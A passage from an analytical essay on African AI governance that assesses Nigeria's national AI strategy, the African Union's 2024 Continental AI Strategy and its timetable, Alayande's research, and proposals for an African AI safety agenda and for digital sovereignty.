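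Nigeria's rise is weak evidence that its strategy is working. The two editions differ in structure, and the evidence for the second ends in September 2025, the month Nigeria published the final text. The Index could therefore reflect what the strategy promises, but hardly anything the government did after publishing it. Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress* attributes Nigeria's place to initiatives on AI literacy and children's rights, and cites the strategy's commitments as part of the reason.

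The topic scores are more informative. Nigeria scored 63.45 for trust and safety but only 23.65 for the use of AI in public services, according to Ground News' *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index*. Alayande and his colleagues would expect this gap, because a shortage of skilled officials and reliable systems should matter most in public services.

Nigeria's lead depends partly on what an index measures. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how prepared governments are to use AI in public services. Its 2025 index places Kenya 65th, South Africa 67th and Nigeria 72nd out of 195, according to The Frontier's *Nigeria ranked 72nd on 2025 global govt AI readiness index*.

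Across all the countries in the Index, Alayande's own team found evidence of implementation for 55 per cent of AI governance frameworks, and for 45 per cent of those in the Global South. This is the best support for the argument that implementation lags behind policy, although it is not independent.

### Is it too early to write a strategy?

Abdella and Alayande themselves make a good case for early strategies. A strategy shows that a government is committed, helps it decide where to spend money, and gives investors some certainty about ethics and regulation. It can also set out an industrial policy and show that the country has a stake in global talks on AI.

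Other researchers see further benefits. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* argues that global rules are not enough, and that countries also need their own commitments, such as an AI strategy, backed by strong state institutions. A Carnegie Endowment analysis, reprinted by The Point as *Understanding Africa's AI governance landscape*, finds tangible progress through strategies that promote local uses of AI.

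By contrast, Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* argues that Africa risks more by joining the AI revolution too early than by missing it. It compares the danger to that faced by countries that built factories before they had skilled workers, suppliers or domestic markets. Only 38 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 68 per cent worldwide, and the continent has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo add that African policies place considerable emphasis on AI's opportunities.

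The comparison with factories is a strong argument against spending heavily on AI before there is power to run it, but a weaker one against writing a strategy, which costs little compared with a power station or a fibre network. Waiting also has drawbacks, because public bodies and banks can buy foreign AI systems whether or not their government has a plan. The greater danger is that ministers treat the strategy itself as the achievement, or promise AI in every sector without a budget.

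Nigeria's experience suggests that governments can pursue both a strategy and the alternative that Abdella and Alayande propose. Buza and Taha describe binding rules that existing regulators made while the AI bills waited in parliament. Under a data protection directive in force since September 2025, organisations must assess high-risk automated decisions in advance, monitor their AI tools and stop using those whose risks they cannot control. The central bank requires yearly independent checks, including for bias, of AI models that detect money laundering. Federal bodies need approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. These rules address specific problems, and the bodies that made them already have staff and legal powers. It is still uncertain whether those bodies can enforce the rules, since Alayande and colleagues found enforcement to be weak.

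Most of the larger countries have already decided not to wait. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists 17 African countries that had adopted an AI strategy by April 2026, although Buza and Taha class Algeria's as a draft.

In its 2024 Continental AI Strategy, the African Union calls on member states to write national strategies. In April 2025, the month the essay appeared, delegates at a summit in Kigali committed themselves to national AI policies. Abdella and Alayande mention the continental strategy but do not address the African Union's request, which conflicts with their advice if it means a separate AI strategy for each of 55 very different states. The Kigali commitment is more flexible, because a government could meet it with an AI chapter in its digital plan and a few rules its regulators can enforce. For a country with Zambia's resources, that would probably be more useful than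 another two-year programme for the whole economy.

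## How can African countries gain a say in how AI is governed?

AI systems in African countries often come from American or Chinese companies, and African governments have had little influence on the international rules for them. Alayande and his co-authors argue that African countries would have more say if their researchers collected evidence on how AI works locally, their governments agreed on common positions, and an African institute tested AI systems for safety. Some of this work had begun by late 2026, but mostly as separate projects in single countries or with foreign money. The African Union's plan for AI was still in its first phase, and no government had to follow it.

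### African evidence on generative AI

Alayande wrote one of the earliest of these works, a 2023 comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, with Rachel Adams, Jerry John Kponyo and others. It came out of a workshop in Kigali, Rwanda, in June 2023, according to Research ICT Africa's *Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2023). The Gates Foundation paid for the workshop, where participants discussed how to build evidence for the responsible design and use of generative AI in places with few resources. Adams, the lead author, said the comment was meant to highlight Africans' capacity to set their own strategies for the technology.

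*Generative AI in low-resourced contexts* (Alayande, 2023) gives more detail on what researchers needed to find out. Alayande wrote the post after a roundtable at the same conference, where Adams proposed looking for harm at three levels. An AI system may be faulty, for example if it is biased or invents answers. It may widen inequalities by displacing workers. It may also damage public debate through disinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images).

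Alayande wanted researchers to assess the effects of tools already in use and to ask the public where AI is welcome. One of his examples shows why this evidence has to be local. Corrupt officials who pad their budgets might obstruct an AI system that forecasts spending, which a test of the system's accuracy would not reveal. He also preferred rules for particular sectors to restrictions on particular models, because a model that is too risky in one sector may do little harm in another. He and Abdella later gave similar advice, that governments should regulate specific problems.

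The post gives many examples of generative AI in use, such as farm advice in India and HIV care in South Africa, but no results on whether people were better off. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *Mapping the potential and limitations of using generative AI technologies*. Alayande is the fourth of many authors. They draw on the experience of researchers in low- and middle-income countries who use generative AI on social and economic problems, and they find considerable potential and considerable obstacles. People who build such tools know the obstacles well but judge the benefits less reliably. The authors still call for more evidence, more than two years after the Kigali workshop.

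### The Continental AI Strategy

Evidence gives African countries influence only if their governments use it in negotiations, preferably together. The main attempt at a common position is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which the union's Executive Council adopted in Accra in July 2024. It has five focus areas:

- using AI for development, especially in agriculture, health, education and public services
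- reducing risks to rights, safety, peace and the environment
- building up electricity, broadband, computing, data and skills
- co-operating within Africa and with other regions
- attracting public and private investment

The African Union sets out fifteen action areas for meeting these aims. For the public sector, it recommends starting with small experiments, training civil servants and sharing examples in a regional database. It also recommends standards for buying AI systems, and public registers that list the systems in use, the people they may affect and how to complain. A register helps only if officials answer the complaints. Alayande's British research supports the emphasis on skills and procurement.

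Most international meetings on AI take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and African officials may not hear about them or may lack the technical knowledge to take part. Many of the African experts who do attend have moved abroad. The African Union therefore plans to train diplomats, agree on common positions before major events, use its seat in the G20 group of large economies and encourage its members to host meetings. These measures address the obstacles directly and are cheap compared with data centres.

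Attendance alone will not bring much influence, however. Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, discusses the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Participants came from around the world, but a few powers still controlled the infrastructure and the agenda. European law affects foreign companies because they want to sell in Europe, while American platforms and Chinese equipment bring their makers' choices to other countries. The African Union has no comparable power over companies, but Spiniello sees its strategy as an example of how countries can co-ordinate their positions before negotiations reach the final stage.

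Because the strategy is non-binding, it depends on the union's members to carry it out through their own national strategies. The short section on resources promises to seek funds without naming a sum. The timetable is also slow:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Preparation |
| 2025–2026 | National strategies, governance bodies, fundraising, training, an advisory board and centres of excellence |
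| 2027 | Review |
| 2028–2030 | Core projects |

The core projects would start about four years after the union adopted the strategy. That schedule may be realistic for power lines and training, but AI will have changed a lot by then, so the 2027 review will have to change more than the indicators.

### Alayande's part in the strategy

It is unclear how much of the strategy is Alayande's work. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Africa's New AI Strategy* (2024) states that he and Adams were "deeply involved" in the drafting and consultation. He also lists the strategy among his projects in his University of Oxford profile. But the acknowledgements name dozens of people, including Adams but not Alayande.

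The omission is only weak evidence against the Center's account. The acknowledgements also mention unnamed African experts, and the acknowledgements in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) name only organisations. Alayande probably did contribute, but no public record shows which parts he worked on.

The Global Center on AI Governance published an analysis of the African Union's AI strategy in August 2024. The analysis uses Nigeria's AI strategy as a case study of how to involve different groups, and points to gaps in international partnerships and data governance. The Center's announcement names no author, so the analysis should be credited to the Center and not to Alayande. The Center had helped to write the strategy it was assessing, in which the African Union recommends using the African Observatory on Responsible AI to carry out the strategy.

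### Progress by late 2026

The first phase ends this month. Its clearest result is the number of national strategies. The African Union counted six stand-alone strategies in 2024, and the OECD counted 17 by April 2026. More are coming. Gabon's officials and development partners have reviewed a draft, according to Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (2026). The continental strategy may have encouraged these national strategies, but several countries, including Nigeria, had started theirs before the union adopted it.

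Some governments are also creating AI institutions. *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in June Rwanda approved its first public body devoted entirely to AI. The headline calls Rwanda the first African country with such an institution. This is doubtful because Nigeria already had a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.

Joint action has produced less. The African Union has appointed a group of experts to advise it on AI, peace and security, as the strategy proposed. Other continental projects depend on outside money. In June 2026 a peacekeeping training centre in Ghana launched one on AI and cybersecurity governance, in partnership with the United Nations Development Programme and with funds from Japan, according to allAfrica's *Kaiptc Launches Continental Ai Cyber Security Project* (2026). In the same month African and European organisations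 began a four-year project to bring African perspectives into global AI rules, as Whitehead reports in *Pan-African Research Consortium Launches 4-Year AI Governance Project to Centre African Values* (2026). Foreign-funded projects can still be useful, but they may end when their grants do.

Turobov (2025) makes a more general criticism in *Strategic paradox*, based on 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. Apart from the AI strategy and a few directives, most were broader digital policies or communiqués. He found non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and fragmented co-ordination. He also noticed that the union treats its lack of infrastructure as a reason to plan ambitiously, in the hope that a plan will attract money and build institutions. This can work, but a plan does not itself supply electricity to the about 590 million Africans who have none.

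Turobov studied texts, so his evidence is good on how the African Union writes policy but weaker on what it does. He called the targets due in 2025 the decisive test, although the first phase of the strategy runs until the end of 2026.

Accounts of the consultation differ too. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, report that the union consulted stakeholders before it adopted the strategy. But civil society groups also sent an open letter to the union and African policymakers. They had received no answer when Kristophina Shilongo and two of the groups, Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, wrote about the letter for the Mozilla Foundation. Both accounts can be true, since the union may have consulted invited experts without answering the letter.

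### What AI safety means in Africa

A year after the union adopted its strategy, 25 researchers, including Alayande as ninth author, published a plan for the part on AI safety. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) defines AI safety broadly, as concerned with significant threats from AI to the security of people and the environment.

They take their three categories of risk from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* and apply them to Africa:

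- **Malicious use** includes election disinformation, fraud, deepfake abuse of women and surveillance. OpenAI banned accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to produce comments during Ghana's presidential election.
- **Malfunction** includes errors and bias in models that developers trained mostly on Western data. Power cuts can also stop an AI diagnostic tool in the middle of its work.
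- **Systemic risks** include the loss of call-centre and other outsourced jobs, pressure on scarce water, and electronic waste.

This definition helps governments notice systems that are already harming people, such as a faulty loan system or a police camera network, which they might overlook if they considered only the most advanced models. But it also allows almost any problem with digital technology to count as AI safety, which makes it hard to decide what a small institute should do first.

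The evidence for the risks is uneven. Segun and colleagues cite disinformation during the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018, before generative AI was widely used. They also cite a Nigerian request for the power to delete Twitter posts, which did not require AI. Their doubts about language models' ability to do mathematics have also quickly become outdated. Their examples of fraud, surveillance and biased data are more convincing.

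### The 26.8 per cent figure

Segun and colleagues report in their abstract that only 26.8 per cent of the states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers found evidence on this topic in 11 of the 41 African countries they looked at.

Researchers counted a country if they found evidence under even one of the Index's three pillars, so a university project could be enough even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya (2.4 per cent of the countries) had evidence under all three, and its framework was only a passage in a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety.

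The figure was also old when the paper appeared, because the evidence ended in November 2023. It leaves out South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework, which has a section on safety and security. The figure gives a rough indication that few African countries had begun work on AI safety by 2023, but it is too old to describe the situation in 2026.

### Five proposals

Segun and colleagues propose a five-part plan. The difficulties in the last column are not theirs.

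| Proposal | What it involves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Policy based on human rights | Legal safeguards, ways to hold AI users to account, and a voice for affected communities | Governments would have to limit their own use of AI |
| An African AI safety institute | Testing African models, studying risks, evaluating advanced foreign models and advising regulators | Specialists, computing power and steady funding |
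| Public AI literacy | Online courses, school lessons and media campaigns | Teachers and material in many languages |
| An early warning system | Real-time detection of deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages | Access to platforms' data, and the risk of surveillance |
| An annual African Union forum | A yearly report, model rules and joint negotiations with technology companies | Agreement among 55 governments |

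Segun and colleagues give no budget for any of this. The institute would probably be the hardest to staff. An AI safety institute is a public body that studies AI systems for serious risks, and much of its work is running automated tests on advanced models. Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. But without waiting for its own, the institute could use a developer's online service to test whether a commercial model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa or Amharic. It would mainly need fluent speakers, doctors and people who can design a fair test. Such tests would be a sensible place to start, because few foreign institutes are likely to do them well.

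The early warning system is the riskiest proposal. It would look for malicious content on social media, radio and messaging services, and alert communities, journalists and the authorities. But the authors warn that many African leaders have a poor record of tolerating opposition. A government could use such a system to find its critics. An independent operator that examined only public posts would reduce this danger, though it would miss rumours in private groups. The language tests don't have this problem and could go ahead separately.

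Two of the proposals already have political backing on paper. In 2024 the African Union called for an annual conference on AI safety and a centre of excellence to analyse AI's risks. Segun and colleagues acknowledge the conference but do not mention the centre. They mainly add model testing, a mandate of at least ten years for the forum, and joint negotiations with technology companies. Joint negotiation could give African countries real influence, because a company can more easily refuse one small state than 55 together. But it is politically difficult, because governments compete for the same companies' data centres.

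Governments have since taken some steps in the same direction, though there is no evidence that the paper prompted them. In September 2026 Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said discussions on AI safety had gained momentum after Presidents William Ruto and Emmanuel Macron met, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Kenya is a natural candidate to lead because it already belongs to the international network of safety institutes.

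Eswatini, one of Africa's smallest countries, has gone further. On 27 October its standards authority and an organisation called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence (allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026)). They plan a laboratory that would test AI systems against local conditions. According to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*, they also want to rely less on foreign assessments. The centre is close to what Segun and colleagues proposed, but the laboratory is still only planned, and other countries would have to accept its results before it could serve the continent.

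### Co-operation and control

Alayande's doctoral research concerns a difficulty shared by all these plans. African countries need partners to develop AI, but they also want digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data, computing, standards and rules their digital systems depend on. In his University of Oxford profile, he asks how international institutions promote co-operation on AI while the international order is fragmenting, and how low- and middle-income countries balance the demands of that co-operation against their own sovereignty. He is studying the organisations and rules behind joint AI and data infrastructure projects in South Africa and India.

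On 3 March 2026, he gave an online talk on the two countries' AI development strategies for Oxford's Changing Character of War Centre, according to a University of Oxford announcement. His profile lists no publications from the project, so these are still research questions.

The African Union's strategy shows why they are hard. The union wants AI development to rely mainly on African investment, but it admits that private African finance is insignificant and plans to raise money from foreign governments and companies. The choices also differ for each part of sovereignty:

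- **Data.** Countries could pool data to build better models for African languages and health systems. How much control over their citizens' records would they have to give up?
- **Computing.** A foreign company can build a data centre sooner than most African governments could. Segun and colleagues mention a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya from Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and $430 million that Huawei planned to invest in African data centres. What terms would let a government change supplier later, or keep sensitive data under its own law?
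- **Standards.** International standards help African firms to sell abroad. Can countries with few specialists influence those standards, or will they mostly adopt them?

India and South Africa are useful to compare because their bargaining positions are so different. India has about as many people as the whole of Africa, and its single government can offer companies access to that entire market. South Africa has far fewer people and can offer access on that scale only together with its neighbours. If Alayande finds that India keeps control mainly because of its size, African countries could follow its example only by negotiating jointly.
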